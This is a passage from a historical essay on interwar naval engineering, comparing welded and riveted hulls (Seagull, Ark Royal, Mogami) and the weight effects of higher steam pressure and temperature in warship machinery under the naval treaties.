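The welded panel is about 13 per cent lighter. More than half of the saving comes from the overlap and the strap, and most of the rest from the stiffeners. The example leaves out the angle bars at right-angled joints, which would increase the percentage saved, and the fittings and castings that weigh the same either way, which would reduce it.

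It also keeps the plate at half an inch in both versions, although rivet holes weaken a plate. A ¾-inch rivet needs a slightly larger hole, and a row of such holes 3 inches apart removes 27 per cent of the plate's width, leaving 73 per cent to carry the load when waves stretch the deck. The 1937 U.S. Naval Institute writer, who preferred rivets for the hull, conceded that a welded joint comes close to the strength of intact plate and a riveted one never does. A designer could in principle make the welded plate thinner, but he could seldom use the whole margin because of the risk of buckling.

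### Seagull and Leda

In 1936 the Admiralty decided to test the value of welding by building two minesweepers of the same class in parallel. Private shipbuilders were reluctant to weld such thin plates, so the work went to Devonport Dockyard. It welded the whole hull of one ship, the Seagull, and riveted the other, the Leda, except for her bulkheads. The National Maritime Museum's *HMS Seagull (1937), construction of the Hull at Devonport* (1937) is an album of 23 photographs of the welded hull, taken between March and October of that year.

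A. Nicholls, the dockyard's constructive manager, published the results in 1939, and Brown summarises them. The Leda's weight in the table is calculated from the Seagull's 313 tons and the 10 per cent saving.

| | Seagull | Leda |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Lengthwise | Crosswise |
| Joints between plates | Flush, welded | Lapped, riveted |
| Bulkheads | Welded | Welded |
| Weight of structure | 313 tons | About 348 tons |
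| Time to build the structure | Slightly longer | Slightly shorter |
| Cost of the structure | Lower | Higher |
| Cost of testing with water | 45 per cent lower | Higher |

The Seagull's captain, Commander T. W. Marsh, reported that she floated 3 inches higher than her riveted sisters, which is consistent with a saving of about 35 tons. A ship of her size, about 245 feet by 33, sinks roughly an inch for every 13 tons added, so 3 inches corresponds to about 40 tons.

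Some of the Seagull's 10 per cent saving over the Leda may come from its framing rather than from welding. R. Baker, who designed the Seagull's structure, ran the frames lengthwise to make welding easier, but lengthwise frames also resist buckling better. On the other hand, the Leda already had welded bulkheads, which narrowed the difference between the ships, and the yard had ordered the Seagull's steel for a riveted ship, which limited what Baker could do with it. Nicholls thought an unconstrained design would save more than 10 per cent.

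The cost result is weaker. Nicholls compared direct labour without overheads, and did not charge the Seagull for the dockyard's welding school, which must have been fairly expensive. The dockyard had also taken unusual care. It employed 20 welders on average and 41 at the peak, kept records of each man's performance, and took even more care in choosing their supervisors. Welders work best from above, where gravity holds the molten metal in place, so the yard built sections of the double bottom upside down and then turned them over. The derricks could lift only 2½ tons, which limited the size of these sections.

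Marsh had gone to sea with some fears about his novel ship, but he found that she vibrated much less than riveted ships and had none of their small leaks or creaking in waves. Her smooth sides and lighter hull made her faster and greatly reduced her fuel bill. She spent much of the Second World War in the Arctic, where cold makes steel more brittle, and Brown found no reports of trouble with her hull.

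### Ark Royal, Taigei and De Ruyter

The aircraft carrier Ark Royal was a much larger test. Her designers worked to 22,000 tons because they hoped the 1936 treaty would limit carriers to that figure. When it set 23,000 instead, it was too late to use the extra thousand tons. The builders, Cammell Laird of Birkenhead, welded about 65 per cent of the structure, including the bulkheads, decks, upper sides and all of the forward 100 feet. They used 260 tons of electrodes and put 150 welders on the ship and another 50 on the ground beside her.

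According to Brown, welding saved about 500 tons in Ark Royal, equal to half the weight of her armament but only 2.3 per cent of her displacement. The figure is a calculation, since no riveted Ark Royal was built for comparison, but it is believable. If the whole structure would have weighed between a third and a half of her 22,000 tons with rivets, welding made the welded part 7 to 10 per cent lighter.

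Japan's large submarine depot ship Taigei, launched in 1933, had an all-welded hull, and Brown puts the weight saving at about 15 per cent. She had no riveted sister ship, so this figure too must rest on an estimate of what she would have weighed if riveted. It is slightly higher than the worked example's figure and probably applies only to the structure.

The Dutch cruiser De Ruyter (1933–36) was also all-welded, apparently without problems. Germany welded about 90 per cent of the structure of its armoured ships, which cracked a fair amount but not seriously. By the mid-1930s, then, a navy could weld most of a large warship if it chose the steel carefully and accepted some repairs.

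### Shrinkage and locked-in stress

Almost all the difficulties arose because the weld shrank as it cooled. Steel shrinks by about 0.12 per cent for every 100 °C that it cools, and mild steel yields when stretched by about the same amount. If rigid plates keep a weld from shortening, it therefore reaches its yield strength after cooling by only 100 °C, and it starts at some 1,500 °C. Most of this shrinkage does no harm, because hot steel is soft and stretches easily. But over the last few hundred degrees the weld either pulls the plates out of shape or stays stretched between them, with a stress close to its yield strength locked into the joint.

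German builders welded a 46-foot vessel solely to study how welding distorted a hull, and photographs showed the bow and stern rising off the blocks as the work went on. *Welding for Ship Construction Saves Weight, Reduces Cost* (Kreutzberg, 1929) reported that James Owens, director of welding at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia, showed these photographs to an audience in Philadelphia in 1929. Owens said that builders knew in a general way how a hull moved but needed precise figures.

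By 1937 Devonport had figures for weld shrinkage. Its builders expected a bulkhead to shrink by half an inch in 30 feet and cut the plates accordingly. When they launched the Seagull, she was a quarter of an inch shorter than designed and her forefoot, the lower end of the bow, had risen 1¾ inches. Cammell Laird also controlled the overall distortion of the Ark Royal, but the plates bowed between their stiffeners. The bowed plates buckled more easily and were expensive to straighten.

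Locked-in stress worried people more because they could not see it. Owens recalled that early in his career it was not unusual for a welded joint to break "with a cannon-like report" hours after the welder had finished. The 1937 American writer admitted that a generous safety factor removed much of the danger, though it also added back some of the weight that welding saved.

Later evidence suggests that this fear was exaggerated for mild steel. Many American merchant ships cracked during the Second World War, and Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* records that an official inquiry found locked-in stresses did not contribute materially to the failures. The inquiry blamed "notch sensitive" steel, in which a crack could run from a small flaw at the temperatures where the ships sailed. The tanker Schenectady broke where a bad weld coincided with a badly designed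 detail. TWI, the British welding institute, gives the average stress in her deck as only 68 newtons per square millimetre (about 10,000 lb per square inch), roughly a quarter of what mild steel bears before it yields. Steel of the same quality had been good enough for riveted ships.

Riveted ships cracked too, but a crack usually stopped at a riveted seam because the next plate was a separate piece of metal. Nobody had designed the overlapping seams to stop cracks, but once welding removed them, a crack could continue across the ship.

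### Why high-tensile steel cracked

A welding arc heats a narrow band of plate on each side of the joint until it glows. When the arc moves on, the cold metal around the band cools it within seconds, hardening it as quenching in water would. Mild steel hardens only a little, but the carbon and manganese that gave Ducol and similar steels their strength also make them harden far more. In these steels, the band becomes hard and brittle where the shrinking weld pulls hardest. Hydrogen from damp electrode coatings weakens it further, and a crack may open hours or days later.

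Welding engineers later adopted a rule of thumb for the danger: add the percentage of carbon to one-sixth of the percentage of manganese, and take care if the total exceeds about 0.4. (The full version has terms for other elements.) For a mild steel with 0.2 per cent carbon and 0.5 per cent manganese, the total is 0.28. For a steel with the 1.5 per cent manganese of Taniyama's bridge Ducol and, at a guess, 0.25 per cent carbon, it is 0.50. To weld such a steel, the welder has to warm the plate first so that it cools more slowly, and keep the electrodes dry, precautions that shipyards in the early 1930s had not yet worked out.

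In about 1936 C. E. Sherwin, a constructor at Chatham Dockyard, told the Institution of Naval Architects that D quality steel could be welded. Lillicrap, by then in charge of the Admiralty's cruiser designs, replied that some welds had been satisfactory but too many had failed without explanation for designers to trust them. Designers made one important exception in the Ark Royal, which had a welded bulkhead behind her torpedo protection, made of two ¾-inch layers of a similar steel called D1. The Admiralty tested a full-size copy of this bulkhead. The test records have not been found, but the diaries of Goodall, the chief designer, suggest that the copy failed badly when it was too late to change the ship. After a torpedo sank the Ark Royal in 1941, Goodall feared the bulkhead was to blame and was relieved to learn that it was not.

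Designers therefore could not add the full saving from welding to the saving from stronger steel. For example, if welding saved 10 per cent of Lillicrap's 5,300-ton cruiser hull, it would save 530 tons. The earlier estimate for high-tensile steel was about 330 tons, assuming that bending set the thickness of a quarter of the hull. Together, the savings would be 860 tons. If the yard has to rivet that quarter, it can weld only the other three-quarters, and the total falls to about 730 tons. Both totals are too high, since the hull group includes fittings that neither method lightens.

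By this estimate, the conflict between welding and high-tensile steel reduced the weight saving by 130 tons but left most of it intact. The sensible compromise was to use riveted high-tensile steel amidships, where the bending is greatest, and welded mild steel elsewhere. Chatham did roughly this in its cruisers. It welded the sides and main deck only over the forward 80 feet, and also welded the other decks, the bulkheads and the framing of the double bottom.

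Welding could benefit submarines more, but the benefit came later. It saved enough weight on the frames to make the hull plating an eighth of an inch thicker, which added 50 feet to the diving depth. The strong steel that Britain used for submarines before the war did not weld well, however, and S quality steel, which was easier to weld, became available only in 1943.

### The rebuilding of Mogami

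Japan tried to get the full weight savings of both welding and Ducol steel in the Mogami class, large cruisers with an announced displacement of 8,500 tons, by designing them with almost entirely welded Ducol hulls. Brown says that the success of the Taigei led to this decision. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because most of the Mogami's hull was complete before the Taigei went to sea as a commissioned ship. According to WW2DB, the Taigei entered service on 31 March 1934, and the Kure dockyard had launched the Mogami earlier that month.

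The Mogami's hull cracked seriously on her trials. It cracked again on 26 September 1935, when a typhoon caught part of the fleet some 250 miles east of Honshu during the navy's annual manoeuvres. David Lippman, writing for Warfare History Network, adds that the hull had warped so badly that the crew could not turn the gun turrets.

The navy brought in Yuzuru Hiraga to help with the inquiry, and his papers show how the investigators approached the problem. *最上 船首部溶接歪ニヨル応力計算(進水直前)* (1935) is a hand-drawn sheet of calculations, dated 13 December, for the stress that welding distortion caused in the Mogami's bow just before her launch. A second sheet, *最上 公試状態 溶接ノ影響ヲ考ヘタルトキノ静水中ニ於ケル計算上ノ船体歪ト実際歪トノ比較曲線*, dated 21 December, compares the calculated and actual distortion of her hull in still water, after allowing for the welding. The investigators evidently suspected that the ship had carried harmful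 stresses before she went to sea. The same file also covers a destroyer and the aircraft carrier Soryu.

The navy then removed all of the Mogami's outer plating and replaced it with riveted Ducol amidships and welded mild steel at the ends. Chatham had chosen almost the same compromise out of caution. After this and other alterations, including bulges to correct her top-heaviness, she displaced about 11,200 tons.

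The typhoon did its worst damage to two older destroyers, the Hatsuyuki and the Yugiri, whose bows broke off. Welding was not the direct cause, according to Hideo Kobayashi in *The 4th Fleet incident*, an account for a Japanese database of engineering failures. The destroyers were too weak, so their forward decks wrinkled as the ships pitched, and repeated pitching turned the wrinkles into cracks. In July an officer had found similar slight wrinkles in a sister ship, the Murakumo, and had advised the navy to reconsider sending the class on manoeuvres. His superior feared a scandal and had only the Murakumo strengthened.

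Kobayashi traces the weakness to the treaties, because the navy had tried to fit more guns into ships of limited weight. The inquiry also found that newer ships with welded hulls were weaker than they should have been. The navy went back to riveting the joints that a ship's strength depended on, and did not finish strengthening the fleet until the end of 1938. *Japanese Research and Development* (1948), which reprints the findings of an American technical mission, reports that Japan was years behind Britain and the United States in welding by the end of the war. The American investigators criticised both the equipment and the workmanship. Japan's navy had taken the greatest risk with welding but was among the less skilled at it, so the Mogami's cracks are poor evidence of what a careful yard could have done with the same steel.

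### Why the early leaders were slow

Britain and the United States led the world in welding at the end of the First World War. Portsmouth Dockyard began welding tests in August 1917, which the Admiralty hoped would lead to an all-welded ship. The joints were strong enough in tension, but they broke much sooner than plain plate when bent. The yard then welded a 20-foot length of anti-torpedo bulge. In 1918 welders at Richborough in Kent built a barge and claimed savings of 20 to 25 per cent in time and materials.

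Commander Stanley Goodall, the Admiralty's naval constructor in Washington, followed welding work in both Britain and America. Goodall (1919) told American engineers in a lecture that a few shipbuilders regarded the riveted joint as a gift of Providence, a few were said to dream of shipyards without rivets, and most were too busy to try anything until someone proved it worthwhile. Brown infers from Goodall's letters home that Britain was ahead in development and America was more adventurous in use. The Submarine Boat Corporation, an American yard, was welding about 60 frames on each of its ships because this was cheaper than having smiths forge them, according to a continuation of the lecture in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes.

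Wartime yards were mainly trying to save labour. The experts the Admiralty consulted in October 1917 recommended spacing the rivets further apart and adding a weld for strength and watertightness. That reduced drilling and caulking but saved little weight, because the plates still overlapped. Even the early all-welded vessels kept some overlaps. The barge in Goodall's lecture had lapped seams and straps across the ends of its plates, and Britain's first all-welded ship, the coaster Fullagar, launched in 1920, also had lapped seams.

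The Fullagar showed that welds could last. In 1924 she ran aground, which pushed her bottom up by 11 inches over 1,500 square feet, but she stayed watertight. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *First and Famous* records that her tenth annual survey found no rust in the welds, although other parts of the ship had deteriorated. She sank in 1937 only because another ship hit her.

Yet Britain welded almost no warship structure in the 1920s, when the Washington treaty made saving weight important. Brown first points to the choice of D quality steel and aluminium, which committed yards to riveting. The treaty therefore delayed welding at first, because it led designers to choose the quickest way to save weight. Conservative builders and owners, union rules about which trade did which job, and the lack of orders during the depression prolonged the delay.

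Owens explained in 1929 that a private American yard could not afford to build an all-welded ship while so much about welding was unknown. He said Congress ought to pay for one, because every American builder would learn from it, and suggested one of the navy's fifteen new cruisers or, failing that, a destroyer or submarine. At that time American yards welded bulkheads, tanks, ventilators and engine foundations, but not the hull plating and its main joints.

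Inspection was another obstacle. In 1919 W. H. Gard, a British constructor, had asked for a practical way of finding bad welds, since a weld can look sound and be hollow inside. X-rays eventually made this possible, and an article in Maritime History of the Great Lakes mainly credits them for the US Navy's decision to allow welded boilers. Of the first 24 boilers, 23 passed, and the maker rebuilt the one in which the X-rays showed a defect. But no yard could X-ray every joint in a ship, so hulls depended on the honesty and skill of the welders. Some wartime American yards paid welders by the number of electrodes they used, and a few welders filled the gap between plates with whole electrodes and covered them with a thin layer of weld.

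Welding spread faster in the 1930s, but unevenly. By 1931 Cammell Laird was welding the main crosswise bulkheads of the cruiser Achilles, and Chatham went further with the Arethusa, training unskilled men as welders. A welded submarine hull was still a novelty in August 1933, when Science News published *New U. S. Submarine's Hull Joined Together by Welding* (1933). Lord Stanley told the House of Commons that the amount of welding in British warships varied with each yard's experience, and that the Admiralty meant to increase it as far as practicable (Hansard, 1934). Brown thinks this variation explains why cruisers of the same class differed unusually in weight.

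By the end of 1936, London reports described extensive welding in the Ark Royal and plans for more of it in two new battleships. One of these reports, reprinted in the Greymouth Evening Star as *Welded British Warships* (1937), attributed the advance to the need to save weight under the treaties. However, the battleships' main structure and torpedo protection remained riveted.

Witnesses disagreed about what had delayed the adoption of welding. Goodall filled his diaries with complaints about reactionary shipyard managers. Sherwin, whom others remembered as a lone champion of welding, told Brown shortly before his death that there had been very few opponents but a great many small problems, each of which took time to solve. Brown concludes that the cautious progress of the 1930s may have been justified, given what happened to bolder navies, but came a decade too late.

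### The American case for rivets

In February 1937, as the treaty system was collapsing, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute argued that American yards had taken welding too far. They were by then welding destroyer hulls, and he thought that with weight limits about to disappear, the navy should consider welding's disadvantages.

During the First World War, American yards had built some riveted destroyer hulls in thirty days. He thought six months would be optimistic for a welded hull under the same pressure, because every trade had to wait for the welds to shrink. Welding needed no punched holes, but a welder completed only half as many feet of seam in a day as a riveting gang. The zinc on galvanised plates gave off fumes that drove men from their work. Welding also left hollows and bulges in thin plating that still showed in sunlight after painting. He would have kept welding for pipes,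 foundations, fittings and oil-tight joints, where he thought it had no equal, and gone back to rivets for most of the hull.

He also saw the best objection to his case, that the growth factor multiplies any weight rivets add to the hull, with or without a treaty. He replied that nobody had accurate figures for the net saving and that it might be too small to matter. He suggested building two sister ships at the same time, one welded and one riveted. The Admiralty had already ordered such a pair, and Devonport was about to start building them.

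The results weakened several of his arguments. By his own figures, each ton of hull weight added two to four tons of displacement, so the 35 tons saved by welding meant that a riveted ship with the same qualities would be 70 to 140 tons larger. The welded ship took only slightly longer to build. He had claimed that rivets gave a smoother hull, but Marsh reported that welding did. His argument about cost had more support, because the Ark Royal's builders said that their welded work was still slightly more expensive than riveting. However, Sherwin had found that welded structure cost about as much per ton as riveted, and Lillicrap pointed out that this made the welded ship cheaper, since it needed fewer tons.

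Many of the larger savings claimed at the time or later rest on much weaker evidence. Owens credited German builders with bulkheads 47 per cent lighter than riveted ones, but a bulkhead is almost all seams and stiffeners and does not represent a whole hull. He also cited a saving of 550 tons in the first German armoured ship, but that total included savings from alloy steels and light engines. A teaching page from UNC Charlotte gives a saving of 1,000 tons for the hulls of the same class.

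| Ship or part | Claimed saving | Kind of figure | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagull, against Leda | 10 per cent of structure | Measured | Also a change of framing; Leda had welded bulkheads | Brown |
| Ark Royal | About 500 tons | Estimated | Welding of 65 per cent of the structure | Brown |
| Taigei | About 15 per cent | Estimated | All-welded hull | Brown |
| Richborough barge, 1918 | 20–25 per cent | Estimated | Time and materials, not weight alone | Brown |
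| American floating target | 11 per cent | Press | Whole target, which also cost 25 per cent less | Kreutzberg |
| German bulkheads | 47 per cent | Press | Bulkheads only | Kreutzberg |
| First German armoured ship | 550 tons | Press | Welding, alloy steels and engines together | Kreutzberg |
| German armoured ships | 1,000 tons | Later retelling | Hull | UNC Charlotte |

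## Lighter steam machinery through higher pressure and temperature

After the hull, machinery was the heaviest weight group in a treaty cruiser, at 2,100 tons in Lillicrap's design. During the treaty years engineers made warship machinery much lighter, and in one class of battleship they halved its weight. Their most ambitious method was raising the pressure and temperature of the steam. By itself, this saved little of the weight counted under the treaties, because it mainly reduced fuel consumption, and standard displacement excluded fuel.

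### The plant and where its weight lay

A steam warship burned oil in its boilers to heat water in narrow tubes around a furnace. The water turned to steam, which collected in a drum. In newer ships the steam then passed through a superheater, another bank of tubes that heated it above its boiling point. The steam then drove a small high-pressure turbine and a larger low-pressure one. Turbines work best at thousands of revolutions a minute and propellers at a few hundred, so gears connected them. A condenser, a box of tubes carrying cold sea water, turned the used steam back into water for the boilers.

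Engineers compare plants by specific machinery weight, the weight of the whole plant per shaft horsepower (shp). *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, the Admiralty paper of about 1928, breaks this weight down by part. The totals below are calculated from the weights of individual parts and their percentages of the whole.

| Part (lb per shp) | Battleship | Cruiser | Destroyer leader |
|---|---|---|---|
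| Boilers | 18.3 | 13.1 | about 12 |
| Propellers and shafting | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Gearing | 11.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Condensers | about 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Whole plant | about 102 | about 46 | about 35 |
| Propeller revolutions per minute | 160 | 300 | 360 |

The battleship's plant weighed almost three times as much per horsepower as that of the leader, a large destroyer that led a flotilla. Little of the difference came from the boilers, and much more came from the gears, shafts and propellers, because the leader's propellers turned more than twice as fast. Power is turning force multiplied by speed, so for the same power a shaft at 360 revolutions a minute needs only 44 per cent of the turning force needed at 160, and every part that carries the force can be lighter. Most of the remaining difference came from the turbines, pipes, funnels, pumps and other auxiliary machines.

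### What a lighter plant cost

Burning more oil per square foot of heating surface allowed a smaller boiler for the same power, but it saved destroyers little weight. Their boilers burned 1.3 to 1.4 lb of oil an hour per square foot, compared with 1.0 lb in cruisers, and this saved only about 1 lb per shp, or 2 per cent of the plant's weight. The heating tubes were only part of a boiler's weight, and the drums and furnace brickwork did not shrink in proportion. The higher burning rate also made destroyer boilers markedly less reliable and wore them out sooner.

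Faster propellers could save more weight, since about 40 per cent of the machinery weight depended directly on propeller speed. But a fast propeller wastes more power, so the ship needs a bigger engine, which can cancel the saving. A fast propeller can also create vapour bubbles in the water, which pit the blades and shake the ship.

Designers could also save weight by using fewer compartments and spare machines. A battleship had many small boilers and engines in separate spaces, with duplicate pumps, so that one hit could not stop her. Cruisers had less of this protection and destroyers almost none. Two propeller shafts weighed less than four, but the larger cruisers kept four because propellers gave trouble when a single shaft carried very high power.

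Designers were also tempted to save weight by cutting reserve capacity. A condenser that can cope with tropical water and dirty tubes weighs more than one that just suffices on a trial in home waters. According to the Admiralty paper, past designs had tended to reach their contract power only under the best conditions. *Recent Developments in the Design of Machinery for Destroyers*, a later Admiralty paper, reports that scale in the condenser tubes of the wartime V and W destroyers reduced the vacuum to as little as 23 inches of mercury, out of a possible 30, on full-power trials and slowed the ships. Their official horsepower did not reflect this loss.

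Thinner parts left a smaller margin for stresses that nobody could calculate, so the Admiralty reduced thickness slowly and tried each reduction first in less valuable ships. Special steels did not offer a quick solution because many of them depended on heat treatment, which makers could not apply evenly to a large forging.

Some attempts to save weight failed. In the E class destroyers the Admiralty replaced riveted boiler drums with solid forged ones, expecting them to be lighter, but the makers could not machine the forgings accurately enough. In the Exmouth, the only ship that allowed a direct comparison, the boiler with riveted drums weighed about 220 lb less than those with forged drums. The forged drums also cost considerably more, and later classes used riveted drums again.

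Other savings were tiny. Designers curved the boiler tubes so that one spare could replace any tube of the same diameter, and ships could carry fewer spares. Kingcome (1949), a former engineer-in-chief of the navy, gives this in *Marine Engineering in the Royal Navy* as an example of the extreme lengths to which the Washington treaty drove his department.

The G class destroyers saved more weight by omitting the separate cruising turbines of the E and F classes. Those turbines needed clutches to disconnect them at high speed, and the Admiralty decided that they were too complicated for a destroyer. It added extra nozzles and a set of fixed blades to the main turbine instead. This change and a shorter boiler room cut the length of the machinery spaces from 126 feet to just under 118. The whole ship became shorter and lighter, so it needed only 34,000 shp, compared with 36,000 in the earlier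 classes.

### Why hotter steam does more work

A steam engine turns heat into work as the steam passes from a high temperature to a low one. The sea sets the lower temperature, and the strength of hot metal limits the upper one. *A Marine Installation Employing High Pressure Steam*, an Admiralty paper on the Clyde steamer King George V, explains that designers could still improve economy at a given maximum temperature by raising the pressure. Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, at about 422 °F at 300 lb per square inch and 489 °F at 600. The water therefore takes in more of its heat at high temperature, and that heat can yield more work.

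Standard steam tables allow an estimate of the gain. They give heat in British thermal units (Btu), each enough to warm a pound of water by 1 °F. Steam at 300 lb per square inch and 625 °F, the usual conditions in new British ships by 1928, holds about 1,327 Btu per pound. The water returning from the condenser already held about 70, so the boiler has supplied 1,257. If the steam expands perfectly down to a condenser pressure of 1 lb per square inch, it keeps 912 Btu and gives up 415 as work.

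One horsepower-hour is 2,545 Btu. If the turbines and gears deliver 70 per cent of the ideal work of 415 Btu per pound of steam, the plant needs 2,545 / (0.7 × 415), or 8.8 lb of steam per shp each hour. If the boiler gets 75 per cent of the heat out of oil that holds 19,000 Btu per pound, making this steam takes 0.77 lb of oil. The table repeats the calculation for other steam conditions with the same two efficiencies.

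| Steam | Heat supplied per lb of steam (Btu) | Ideal work per lb (Btu) | Steam per shp-hour (lb) | Oil per shp-hour (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 lb per sq in, not superheated | 1,132 | 352 | 10.3 | 0.82 |
| 300 lb per sq in, 625 °F | 1,257 | 415 | 8.8 | 0.77 |
| 500 lb per sq in, 750 °F | 1,314 | 473 | 7.7 | 0.71 |
| 600 lb per sq in, 850 °F | 1,365 | 511 | 7.1 | 0.68 |

Raising the steam pressure from 300 to 600 lb and the temperature to 850 °F cuts the steam needed by 19 per cent but the oil by only 12 per cent, because each pound of hotter steam takes more heat to make. The measured gain could be larger or smaller, because real plants also differed in their pumps, feed heating and turbine quality.

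### Treaty tons or miles

Only part of this gain helped a designer working to a treaty limit. Moving from 300 lb steam to 600 lb reduces the heat the condensers remove by about 16 per cent. If condensers shrink in proportion to that heat, and boilers in proportion to the oil they burn, the Admiralty's cruiser figures give a saving of about 1.6 lb per shp on the boilers and 0.4 lb on the condensers. In a cruiser of 80,000 shp, the power of the Kents, this saves about 70 tons.

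Even 70 tons is optimistic, since higher pressure needs thicker drums. The steam pipes would save almost no weight. At twice the pressure, the steam would take up half the space, so the pipes could be narrower, but their walls would have to be thicker relative to their diameter, and a foot of pipe would weigh about the same.

If the 12 per cent fuel saving also held at cruising speed, a Kent could cover the same distance on about 380 tons less oil, or go 14 per cent further on her full 3,200 tons. But oil didn't count towards standard displacement, so only the 70 tons saved on machinery, out of about 450 tons in total, could go into guns or armour.

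This way of counting affected what designers fitted. In a ship with no treaty limit, a feed-water heater that weighed 20 tons and saved 3 per cent of the oil, or 96 tons, would save almost five times its own weight. In a cruiser already at 10,000 tons, designers would have to remove 20 tons of armour to fit it. A navy that wanted more range could instead enlarge the oil tanks, which added only the weight of the extra steel to the ship's treaty tonnage.

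Kingcome says that British designers tuned their turbines for the greatest efficiency at full power because the treaty had made saving weight the top priority. The boilers have to supply the turbines at full power, so a turbine that uses less steam at full power needs smaller boilers. Tuning the turbines for a lower power would have saved oil at cruising speeds, but it would have made the machinery somewhat heavier and bulkier. Warships seldom steamed at full power for long, so the treaty had given Britain an incentive to build engines that wasted oil at the speeds its ships used most.

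An air preheater uses waste heat from the funnel gases to warm the air for the furnace, while an economiser uses it to warm the boiler's feed water. The Admiralty chose the preheater mainly because of weight, and fitted it in most cruisers and larger ships after a trial in 1931. Few destroyers received one, however, because of its drawbacks in small ships. In the destroyer Decoy it improved boiler efficiency by 3 to 4 per cent at full power, but it required 50 per cent more fan power and added about 3 tons to each boiler, high up in a ship that already carried heavy weights on deck.

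Japan made a different choice under the same definition of displacement. *Japanese Research and Development*, the extracts from an American technical mission's report, describes an apparently concerted effort to fit plants that were economical at cruising speed, even if they were considerably heavier. Distance in the Pacific evidently mattered more to Japan than the treaty's incentive to save weight. But the mission said that poor use of fuel-saving principles had sharply reduced the ships' range. Apart from the destroyer Shimakaze, it found no really new features in the main machinery of Japan's larger surface warships since the late 1930s.

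The mission also claimed that badly designed furnaces left Japanese ships with half the shaft power of American ships of similar tonnage. That cannot be true of the cruisers, since the usual figure for the Mogami is about 152,000 shp, against 100,000 for the American Brooklyn class. The mission's harsher judgements on Japanese engineering therefore need some caution.

### How much lighter British plants became

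The table shows Kingcome's figures for British ships, converted from horsepower per ton of main engines and boilers to pounds per shp. These weights exclude some of the plant, so they are lower than the Admiralty's totals. The V class destroyers come to 29 lb per shp in the table, while *Recent Developments in the Design of Machinery for Destroyers* gives 35.2 lb for the complete machinery of the V and W classes. "Modern" in the table means modern in 1949.

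| Type | Older ship | Lb per shp | Newer ship | Lb per shp | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Queen Elizabeth, as designed | 86 | Queen Elizabeth, re-engined | 44 | 49% |
| | Hood | 66 | Modern big ship | 37 | 43% |
| Cruisers | Hawkins | 57 | Modern cruiser | 30 | 48% |
| | D class | 47 | Modern cruiser | 30 | 36% |
| Destroyers | V class | 29 | Modern destroyer | 24 | 19% |

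Destroyers improved least because their designers had already forced the boilers, left out duplicate machinery and accepted shorter-lived parts, leaving fewer easy ways to save weight.

The battleship Queen Elizabeth provides the clearest comparison, because the navy put new machinery of the same power into the same hull. Main engines and boilers for 80,000 shp weighed 3,080 tons in the original design and 1,570 tons when the rebuilt ship was completed in 1940. The new machinery also took up a third less floor space. The 1,510 tons saved were more than twenty times the estimated saving from high-pressure steam in a cruiser of equal power.

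Britain achieved this with moderate steam. When war broke out in 1939, its large ships used only 400 lb per square inch and 700 °F. The Queen Elizabeth's steam consumption at full power fell by 27 per cent, from 12.8 to 9.4 lb per shp-hour. If the plant's weight had fallen only in the same proportion, it would still have been about 2,260 tons. The other 690 tons of the saving came from making the parts lighter relative to the steam they handled.

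Kingcome credits boilers with most of the general progress. In the early 1920s the largest oil sprayer could feed a furnace 900 lb an hour. Later ones delivered about a ton an hour, so a few large boilers could replace many small ones. The earlier change from coal and wide tubes to oil and narrow tubes had already allowed fewer boilers to produce more power. The battlecruiser Tiger needed 39 boilers for 108,000 shp, and Hood needed 24 for 144,000.

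The turbines and gears also became lighter. A turbine's blades work best at a certain speed through the steam, and a rotor that spins faster reaches that speed with a smaller diameter. The high-pressure turbine ran at 3,000 revolutions a minute in the Kents and at 3,474 in a later cruiser of the same power. The turbines for one shaft fell from about 44 tons to 35, and the gears and their case from 29 to 23. Over four shafts this saved about 60 tons.

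Faster turbines needed gears with a higher ratio, and Britain fell behind in developing them. Double-reduction gears slow the shaft in two stages, so a very fast turbine can drive a slow propeller. Raper, in *Some Reflections on the History of Steam Turbines in the Royal Navy*, recounts that these gears gave trouble in British ships after 1918 and were dropped as unreliable. American engineers had by then found the cause and fixed it. British warships fought the Second World War with single-reduction gears.

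The re-engining also trebled the Queen Elizabeth class's endurance at 10 knots, according to Ingram and Peile (1951) in *Boiler and Turbine Testing*. That is far more than better steam at full power could explain, so most of the gain must have come from turbines and auxiliary machines that wasted less at low speed.

### The Acheron

The steam conditions that navies chose in these years differed widely.

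| Ships | Pressure (lb per sq in) | Temperature (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| British battleship Nelson, 1920s | 250 | 575 |
| British ships, 1928 | 300 | 625 |
| British destroyer Acheron, 1931 | 500 | 750 |
| British large ships, 1939 | 400 | 700 |
| British destroyers, 1939 | 300 | 650 |
| American Farragut class destroyers | 400 | 648 |
| Later American destroyers | 600–650 | 850 |
| German Narvik class destroyer | 1,100 | 930 |

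Britain could have led the move to high-pressure steam. The King George V, a steamer of only 3,500 shp, began her trials in 1926 with boilers working at 550 lb. The Admiralty's observers saw no difficulty that could not be overcome, but they doubted whether the better fuel economy would justify the extra weight and cost. They also regretted that she had air preheaters and special feed heaters, which made it impossible to tell how much of her economy came from the high pressure. According to Raper, her boilers later failed one after another and the idea was discredited.

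The navy's own experiment was the destroyer Acheron. In May 1931 the Admiralty told the House of Commons that she had reached 35.3 knots with 34,400 shp, burning 0.608 lb of oil per shp-hour (Hansard 1931). This was 25 per cent less than the 0.81 lb her sister ships burned.

Her steam conditions cannot account for all of that. The calculation above gives a gain of about 8 per cent for moving from 300 lb and 625 °F to 500 lb and 750 °F. The rest probably came from better turbines, better use of waste heat and the care that engineers take on a special trial. The result was still excellent, and in February 1934 the First Lord told the Commons that no warship had yet achieved a lower fuel consumption at full power (Hansard (1934)).

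He did not mention that the high-pressure turbines gave continuous trouble. Ingram and Peile call the ship a "lame duck", and Raper says that the turbines could not withstand the sudden change of temperature when she slowed down from high power. The navy had sent her to the Mediterranean with the rest of her flotilla, away from the engineers who might have cured the faults. Kingcome thought that tests ashore would undoubtedly have cured them, but the navy had no facilities for such tests, and during the financial crisis it had no money for changes to the ship.

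When rearmament began in 1936, the Admiralty decided to take no more risks and went back to raising pressure in small steps. British destroyers, which normally received new machinery first, entered the war with lower pressures than the battleships, because the navy wanted machinery that was easy to produce and maintain. By the estimate above, this caution added no more than a few dozen treaty tons to a cruiser. It probably had a much larger effect on the range of British ships.

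### Bowen and his critics

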